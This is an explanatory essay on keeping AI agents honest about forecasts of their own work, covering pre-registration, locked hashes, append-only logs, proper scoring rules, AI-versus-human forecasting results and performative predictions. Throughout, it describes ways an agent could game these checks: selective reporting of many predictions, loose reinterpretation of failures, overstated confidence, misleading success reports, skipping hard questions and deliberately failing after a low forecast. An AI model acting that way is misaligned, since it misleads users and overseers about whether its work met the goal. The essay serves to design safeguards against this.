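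Her template for registering such experiments has researchers state the exact model version, the full prompt, a rule for handling refusals, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A dishonest researcher can lie about those earlier attempts, but an agent would find this harder if software outside its control logged every run, because a reader could look for earlier tests in the log.

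### Pre-registering for the next model

A June 2026 proposal would make the result unavailable again. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers who use a language model to analyse data should test their hypothesis on a model that doesn't exist yet:

1. Develop the prompts and analysis on current models.
2. Register the final version, along with a rule for which future models are eligible.
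3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model and report the result.

The eligibility rule has to be exact enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise the researcher could find a reason to skip a model that gave the wrong answer.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers, so that any "discovery" had to be false. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. They assumed none were, since the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was how often the later day was lower in calories in 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The answer was about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or judged the later day lower in at least 53%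 of pairs. They then checked whether the same combination also worked on the next model released.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Hacks that still worked | 26% | 27% |
| Share of all usable results that counted as hacks | 12% | 24% |

The last row, calculated from the published results, helps interpret the others. In the diary task, a combination that had worked on one model was barely more likely than any other to work on the next, so searching beforehand was almost no help. Searching did help in the review task, where 26% is about twice the usual rate. The 27% of diary hacks that survived is less alarming than it looks, because the threshold was only 53%, and a conventional test on 100 pairs would require about 59%.

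The researchers also followed their own advice, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. One of the seven hacks that had worked on the model before it worked on Grok. Waiting for a newer model would not have been enough by itself, because four of the six eligible models released after the registration were vulnerable to at least one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher who was free to search would have found it.

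The method does not seem to hide real effects. When the researchers built a true difference into the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat run on the same model did. The method adds a median delay of about ten days at the pace of releases they studied. The main limitation is that both tasks were yes-or-no judgements on small samples, so the method may work better or worse for other kinds of analysis.

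Many predictions by agents can be tested without an unreleased model. For example, an ordinary registration is enough for a prediction made on Monday about Friday's traffic, because nobody can look up the result yet. It isn't enough when the agent can run the deciding test itself, because the agent could, for example, keep timing the search page on its own machine until it gets a good number. Data the agent has not seen, such as a day of real visits after the registration, would then serve the same purpose as the unreleased model.

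### A worked case with 17 stages

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, November 2026) studies ways to have models produce hypotheses that are true more often than a panel of other models predicts. The hypotheses were about how changes to a neural network affect its accuracy. The panel rated how likely each one was without seeing the results. The researchers could check every hypothesis exactly because complete tables of results already existed for these networks.

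Yang and Shi ran the study in 17 stages and wrote down their predictions before each one. They also defined what would count as "supported" and "refuted", with "inconclusive" for anything in between. These are three of the predictions:

| Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 will do better if it drafts 30 hypotheses and then selects 10 | 1.77 more true hypotheses per run, relative to the panel's expectations | Supported |
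| GPT-6 Astra will do better after reading 100 small experiments than by drafting 40 hypotheses and keeping 10 | 0.88 more on one set of networks, 0.09 more on the other | Supported on the first, refuted on the second |
| A note that its evidence is weak will raise the share of Sonnet's hypotheses that are true by at least 15 points | Up 4 points | Inconclusive |

Without the written threshold, it would have been easy to describe the four-point rise as a modest success.

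The same study also registered a bad measure. At first, the researchers asked the panel only for the probability that a change would have a higher effect under some condition, and treated the remainder as the probability of a lower effect. They overlooked the possibility that the condition made no difference. Suppose a panel thinks "higher" has a 25% chance, "lower" 10% and "no difference" 65%. The original method would give "lower" a 75% chance, so a true "lower" hypothesis would not count as surprising. None of the true "lower" hypotheses could count as surprising, although they made up more than half of all the true ones.

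Reading small experiments led some models to propose more "higher" hypotheses, which raised their scores. This false gain passed three pre-registered stages before an outside audit pointed to the flaw. The researchers then registered a corrected analysis, which refuted the gain in three of four comparisons involving Claude models and was inconclusive in the fourth. They acknowledge that they had already analysed those runs, so the new registration only limited what they could do with existing data.

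Pre-registration had stopped them from changing the measure to suit the results, but it couldn't reveal that the measure was wrong. Yang and Shi recommend also registering a check that the measure must pass before the main test begins. For the search page, the agent could deliberately slow the page down and confirm that the dashboard shows the delay.

### Timestamps and hashes

A registration is useful only if others can tell that nobody has changed it. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. The most common kind, SHA-256, has 64 letters and digits, whatever the file's length. Changing a single comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that produces the same one. If the agent sends its user the hash of Monday's prediction, the user can compute the file's hash on Friday and check that it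 matches. The hash doesn't reveal the prediction, so a company could publish it without giving away its plans.

A hash proves what a file contained but not when someone wrote it. Yang and Shi published hashes for all their plans, but the times came from their own computer, and they describe these as a record, not proof. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) also describes its hashed predictions as local records. An agent that controls a computer could change the clock or replace both the file and its hash.

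The hash therefore has to reach someone else before the result is known. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), for example, the researchers registered their plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026. They also recorded its hash and saved it in their code's version history. The registry let them keep the plan private from rivals for a while, but others no longer had to trust them about when they had registered it. For everyday work by an agent, an automatic email to the user would serve the same purpose.

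### A procedure for an agent

These methods suggest the following procedure:

1. **Record the prediction.** Before starting, the agent writes down the expected result, the test, the deadline and its probability, in wording that a resolver can apply. It lists any trial runs it has already seen, and says in advance what would justify changing the test.
2. **Lock the record.** Software that the agent can't control saves the file, computes its hash and sends both to the user. The agent can still read the file.
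3. **Log deviations.** If the plan changes, the agent adds an entry to a log that it can extend but not edit. The entry gives the time, the reason and any results the agent had already seen.
4. **Judge the original goal separately.** At the deadline, a program, a person or a fresh copy of the model receives the locked prediction and the evidence, without the agent's account of what happened, and decides whether the prediction came true.
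5. **Report the verdict first.** The agent can then describe its deviations and anything else it found, marked as exploratory.

For the search page, the report would begin by saying that the page missed its 600-millisecond target, and only then mention the faster query.

Researchers have already used the first three steps in work with AI. Fujimura's research agent committed its plans before the experiments that relied on them, kept records that it could only add to, and marked each exploratory claim. A reviewer then checked those records. The safeguard against reading files from earlier runs was weaker, because it relied only on the agent following an instruction.

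*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a stricter lock, in which the program that ran the experiments would not start if the plan differed by even a single character from the registered version. Researchers could repeat a failed run only after logging a deviation. One run failed four times, and before the fifth attempt they wrote down that another failure would count as missing data. The fifth attempt failed too, and they reported the data as missing.

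These cases show that the steps are practical, but neither study compared its results with similar work done without them. The evidence for separate judging is indirect, because the models that Khullar and colleagues tested did not know whether their code fixes had worked. No published experiment seems to have tested whether the full procedure makes agents more honest about failed predictions. The first step may not do much alone, since Tetlock's experts defended their original forecasts even with those forecasts in front of them.

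A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Researchers would give the same tasks, some of them impossible, to agents that follow the whole procedure, agents that only write down a prediction, and agents that do neither. People who didn't know which agent wrote which report would then judge whether the reports made it clear when the original goal had not been met.

### How agents could get around it

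An agent could register a hundred predictions in a minute and mention only those that came true. The hash of one prediction doesn't show how many others were registered. Ten independent predictions, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, give about a 40% chance of at least one lucky success. Registries for human researchers face the same risk. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that treating pre-registration as a goal in itself will create a new version of the "file drawer", where studies with unwelcome results go unpublished. Some registries block near-duplicate plans or make every plan public after a set period. For an agent, the software that locks the predictions can number them, and the report can list them all, including any that the agent abandoned.

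Departures from a vague plan are harder to detect because the plan rules out almost nothing. Claesen and colleagues started with 38 registered plans but had to exclude 11. In four cases they couldn't tell which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked basic details, such as how the researchers would analyse the data. Where a remaining plan was ambiguous, they gave the researchers the benefit of the doubt, so vagueness could make a study look more faithful to its plan than it was. To address vague plans, the Edinburgh registry reviewed plans before accepting them. A second model could review an agent's plans in the same way and return any that no result could contradict.

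An agent might also choose tests that it is almost sure to pass. Yang and Shi saw something similar when they had a model improve the instructions for proposing hypotheses and rewarded it for the number of hypotheses that turned out true. The new instructions produced safer hypotheses, which the panel rated 6.2 points more likely on average. The user can prevent this by setting the threshold. If the user doesn't know which target would be demanding, other models could estimate the chance of success before the work starts. If they all estimate 97%, the user learns very little about the agent's plan from a success.

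## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

An agent can attach a dishonest probability even to a precise, locked prediction. Suppose the search-page agent estimates a 70% chance that the page will reach 600 milliseconds by Friday, but reports 90% because a confident plan is more likely to win approval. A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading probabilities that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its true belief. Under such a rule, the agent's expected score is worse if it reports 90% than if it reports 70%.

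### Why honesty gets the best expected score

The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is a proper scoring rule, and the proof is short. Let $q$ be the probability the forecaster believes and $p$ the one it reports. By its own estimate, the event happens with probability $q$, for a penalty of $(1-p)^2$, and fails to happen with probability $1-q$, for a penalty of $p^2$. The expected penalty is

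$$L(p) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$

Adding and subtracting $q^2$ gives

$$L(p) = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. Honesty is therefore the single best policy.

The agent that believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports 90%. The 0.21 reflects real uncertainty about Friday, and the extra 0.04 comes from exaggerating by 20 points. Reporting 75% would add only 0.0025, so an agent that gains anything from sounding confident might still exaggerate slightly.

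Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the probability and the outcome, without squaring. An agent that believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70%, but only 0.30 if it reported 100%. It would therefore have an incentive to round every forecast to 0% or 100%.

The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score. As a penalty, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An honest 70% has an expected penalty of 0.61 under this rule, and 90% has one of 0.76. The two rules differ most in how they treat false certainty:

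| Probability given to an event that does not happen | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The log score suits work in which false certainty is dangerous. It also greatly magnifies the resolver's mistakes, because a single wrong verdict on a near-certain forecast can outweigh dozens of good forecasts. This is a practical concern, since the automated resolver that Bosse and colleagues built mishandled 4 questions in 100.

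Both guarantees hold only on average. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6. If a six comes up, that forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.69, while someone who claimed to be certain of a six has no penalty. Over many rolls, the honest forecaster's average penalty is 0.14 and the other forecaster's is 0.83.

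### The cost of choosing the reading afterwards

The proof assumes that the forecaster can't decide what counts as the event. Monday's original prediction, that the page would be "much faster" this week, breaks that assumption. On a strict reading, the median load time must fall to 600 milliseconds or less. On a loose reading, any measurable improvement counts. Suppose the possible results have these chances:

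| Result by Friday | Chance | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 milliseconds or less | 40% | Success | Success |
| Faster, but above 600 | 40% | Failure | Success |
| No faster | 20% | Failure | Failure |

The strict reading therefore has a 40% chance of success and the loose one 80%. If the agent reports 90%, its expected penalties are

$$\text{Strict: } 0.4(0.1)^2 + 0.6(0.9)^2 = 0.49$$

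$$\text{Loose: } 0.8(0.1)^2 + 0.2(0.9)^2 = 0.17$$

If the user had fixed the strict reading on Monday, an honest forecast of 40% would have received a penalty of 0.24, and the agent's 90% forecast would have received about twice that. But if the agent can pick the reading on Friday, it can use the loose one whenever the page is slightly faster. Its exaggerated forecast then appears to receive a penalty of only 0.17, less than the honest forecast's 0.24.

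An agent that expects to choose the reading later does best by reporting 80%, for an apparent penalty of 0.16. In a sense the rule still rewards honesty, but about whether the agent will find some reading under which it succeeded. With enough readings to choose from, it nearly always will, so it does best by forecasting success with near-certainty every time.

A calibration check would not reveal that an agent is reinterpreting failed predictions as successes. When the agent judges its own forecasts, it counts the events it rated at 80% as happening 80% of the time, even though the result the user had in mind happens only 40% of the time.

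### Accountability in forecasting tournaments

Scores could also change how forecasters respond to being wrong. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers compared holding agencies accountable for measured accuracy with simply blaming them. When an intelligence agency misses an attack, its critics demand more warnings, and when it raises a false alarm, they demand fewer. The agency can satisfy its critics each time by changing how readily it issues warnings, but this trades one kind of error for the other without making the agency better at telling real threats from false ones.

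They argued that blame leads analysts to put their effort into justifying earlier judgments and giving policymakers the answers they want. It may also lead an agency to obscure its record so that critics have less to attack. They proposed instead to agree on measures of accuracy in advance and apply them over many forecasts, though they called their sketch of how much accuracy might improve speculative.

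Tetlock and Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions with written criteria, and the organisers graded the forecasts with Brier scores. The project called its most accurate forecasters superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reviews later research and describes superforecasters as consistently more accurate than a crowd's combined forecasts. It adds that experts often forecast poorly even in their own fields.

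Tournaments have shown that scores can identify people who forecast well. They are much weaker evidence that scoring makes anyone more accurate or less defensive. The tournament scored everyone who took part, so it had no unscored group for comparison, and its volunteers had chosen to have their forecasts graded. A scored forecaster can still argue that a coup nearly succeeded and that the forecast was nearly right, but the argument doesn't change the score.

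The amount of feedback probably matters too. Tetlock and Mellers name weather forecasters and racetrack handicappers among the few groups that research has found to be well calibrated. Both make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results, whereas Tetlock's Soviet specialists waited five years for theirs. An agent's situation is more like the weather forecasters' if it makes several forecasts a day about its own work and somebody records them.

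### Training a model on its score

Developers can use the score directly to train a model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Tetlock, did this with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. The questions covered events 7 to 90 days ahead, and the researchers gave the model only articles published before the forecast date.

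A separate resolver, which never saw the forecasts, judged the outcomes. The criteria also ruled out loose readings. For example, a question about a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine required a written agreement signed by both governments and excluded informal understandings and pauses declared by one side.

During training, the model answered each question eight times. Answers that scored better than their group's average became more likely, and those that scored worse became less likely. The researchers ran this training with five proper scoring rules, keeping the data and settings the same. Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score and two "beta" rules, which put extra weight on a chosen range of probabilities.

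The discrimination column in the table shows how often the model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75% |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74% |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 74% |
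| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 74% |
| Beta, weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 74% |

Training on any of the five rules improved the model. Since 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who answered 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. The original model beat that score by about 0.018, and the best trained version beat it by 0.039, more than twice as much.

Using a statistical breakdown, the researchers estimate that about 60% of the improvement in both the Brier-trained and the log-trained model came from correcting a general bias. Most of the events didn't happen, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original. A simple correction to the original model's answers might have achieved some of this gain without training. The rest of the improvement came from better use of evidence and less random variation between answers.

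The Brier-trained model narrowly had the best Brier score at first, but it lost that lead when the researchers trained three versions with each of the two main rules. The log-trained models averaged 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662, a gap smaller than the differences between versions trained with the same rule. The study gives good reason to train on a proper score but little reason to prefer one of these two. It covers only one base model, and three of its five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions.

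### How models compare with human forecasters

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports the latest Metaculus contest between AI bots and ten professional forecasters. This table shows the bot team's scores against the professionals since the contests began. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

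| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be meaningful, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. The result also applies only to the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

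Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, are similar. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. Around April, only about three months earlier, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had put the superforecasters' Brier score on these questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059.

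Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but its *Not So Fast* raises a fair objection. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the benchmark has to compare them with newer systems by extrapolation. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Contests in which AI systems and people forecast at the same time also support the benchmark's result. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported on 22 August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, though de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.

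ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of 11 August, a program that copied this price would have outperformed 442 of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test. No forecaster had reliably beaten the price after correcting for the number tested. The superforecasters were one of two entries that came close, so matching them on these questions may mostly mean staying near the market price.

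Models without access to the price do worse than the market. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 general-purpose models a dated archive of news articles and had them forecast 230 events. The best model scored 0.546, against 0.498 for market prices. These scores add up the penalties for every possible answer, so they can't be compared with the Brier scores above. Spreading the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771. The market may have had information missing from the archive. Alur and colleagues' system also trailed prices in busy markets, but combining the two beat the price alone, so the system added something the price lacked.

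These records are less informative about an agent's forecasts of its own plans, which are conditional because they estimate what will happen if the plan goes ahead. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander adds that experts think the systems still trail top superforecasters. The other weak spot Alexander identifies is forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one.

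Models may be underconfident about world events and overconfident about their own work. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge towards 50% on world events, for instance answering 60% when the true probability is around 85%. By the formula above, that adds about 0.06 to the expected penalty. Kaddour and colleagues found that models reviewing their own software patches were badly overconfident. A user should therefore keep a separate record of an agent's forecasts about its own work.

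### What the score leaves out

A scoring rule grades only the probability, not any text that accompanies it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark that collects a short explanation from each model with every forecast but scores only the probabilities. Turtel and colleagues likewise did not reward the model's reasoning during training.

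This prevents a persuasive explanation from improving the score, but the score also gives a model no reason to be candid afterwards. An agent could honestly forecast 80%, incur a penalty of 0.64 when the page misses its target, and then misleadingly report that the project succeeded in every way that matters. Turtel and colleagues did not test how their trained models explained failed forecasts, so it is unknown whether the training affects the models' candour. Candour in the report would need its own reward, like the one OpenAI gave for confessions.

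Forecasters can also protect their average score by avoiding hard questions. Someone who answers only when 95% sure expects a Brier score of about 0.05, while an equally honest forecaster who answers coin-flip questions expects 0.25. One solution is to make everyone answer the same questions and penalize missing answers. Ye and colleagues score an unusable forecast as if the model had assigned equal probability to every option. Turtel and colleagues penalize it at least as heavily as the worst valid forecast.

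A skipped yes-or-no question receives a penalty of 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast. An honest forecaster who assigns probability $q$ expects a penalty of $q(1-q)$, which is never above 0.25, and so has no reason to skip. This works only if the forecaster must decide whether to skip before the result is known. Otherwise, an agent could withdraw a failed 80% forecast and reduce its penalty from 0.64 to 0.25. Any decision to annul a question must also be made before the result is known.

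Missing answers can distort comparisons even when no one is deliberately avoiding questions. In Ye and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546 (lower is better) when it could carry notes from one forecast date to the next, and its share of unusable forecasts fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. The notes mainly helped it submit valid answers, since its scores were almost identical when it gave a usable forecast both with and without them.

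A prize for first place can undo the benefits of a proper rule. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that forecasters who care about their rank usually want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose ten forecasters believe an event has a 70% chance of happening and report 70%. An eleventh with the same belief reports 90%. Its expected penalty is higher than theirs (0.25 against 0.21), but it wins outright if the event happens, so it has a 70% chance of taking first place. Forecasters have done this in practice, for example in an annual competition to predict college basketball results.

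A developer creates a similar contest by training twenty versions of a model and releasing whichever scores best. The winner may be the version that took the largest risks and got lucky. Using many questions and retesting the winner on new ones both make this less likely.

### Forecasts an agent can influence

An agent that forecasts its own plan can also affect the result. It can get a perfect Brier score by giving its plan no chance of success and then failing on purpose. It doesn't have to be that extreme. Once the agent has reported $p$, its expected penalty depends on the chance of success $s$ that it goes on to produce:

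$$p^2 + s(1 - 2p)$$

If $p$ is below 50%, the penalty rises with $s$, so the agent scores better by failing. After a forecast of 30%, for example, the penalty is 0.09 for failure and 0.49 for success. A forecast above 50% gives the agent a reason to succeed. Whether training on such a score would produce sabotage is an open question, but nobody should build that incentive into a system that does useful work.

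The obvious fix is to reward success as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, faced a version of this problem when they trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence. A model graded only on its confidence could give deliberately wrong answers and say that it had no confidence in them. They therefore gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the model reports this honestly, the expected reward is

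$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

This always rises with $q$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chances honestly. The log score doesn't work here because its penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of $0.30 - 0.61 = -0.31$, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

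In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a small model on questions that require combining several facts. Adding the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy (62.1% with it, 63.0% without). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21 with the Brier term and 0.46 without it. An error of 0.21 is still large, but training without the Brier term left the model worse calibrated on these questions than it was before training.

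Their proof covers answers that are already fixed when the model states its confidence. An agent that forecasts whether its plan will succeed must still carry out the plan, and a low forecast weakens its incentive to do that well. Under the same combined reward, raising the chance of success by ten percentage points adds 0.18 to the expected reward of an agent that forecast 90%, but only 0.02 for one that forecast 10%. Giving two points for success instead of one would raise these gains to 0.28 and 0.12 without giving the agent a reason to forecast dishonestly. The locked criteria must also define success, since otherwise the agent has even more to gain from interpreting it loosely.

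Having a separate model make the forecast would remove the opportunity for sabotage, but people's reactions to a forecast can also change the outcome. If the forecaster gives the search-page project a 5% chance, the manager may cancel it, which would make the forecast look accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people react to it, and use this as their standard of honesty.

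One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. With $p$ as the published probability, the actual probability is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

There are three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the newspaper publishes 10%, the true chance is 10% and the expected Brier penalty is 0.09. If it publishes 100%, the true chance rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest available. A forecaster optimizing only its score would therefore announce that a run was certain, which would make one very likely, even though the forecast would be slightly too high.

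The example is invented, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not honest, even when only one honest forecast exists. In simulations with five possible outcomes, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common, although the simulations used simple models of how people react.

A carefully designed scoring rule can only partly solve this. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule rewards accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where accuracy has little effect on its score. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

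Changing the training method looks more promising. Developers can repeatedly adjust the forecaster to match the outcomes that its last forecast led to, treating those outcomes as beyond its control, until the forecast stops changing. This method doesn't reward the forecaster for making events more predictable. In the bank example, a forecaster that started below 60% would settle at 10%, and one that started above 60% would settle at 90%. Both forecasts are honest, but one comes with a probable bank run, so someone still has to consider which one the forecaster reaches.

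*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between forecasters, in which one gains only what another loses. If making an event more predictable improves both forecasters' scores equally, neither gains from doing it. The proposal is meant for choosing between plans, but nobody can score a forecast about a plan that was never tried, so a forecaster could talk a manager out of a good plan without penalty. The paper cites earlier work showing that accurate forecasts are possible if the decision-maker is willing to choose at random, giving every plan some chance. That would sometimes mean carrying out a plan that everyone expects to be worse, which a company might accept for small changes to a search page but not for a large investment.
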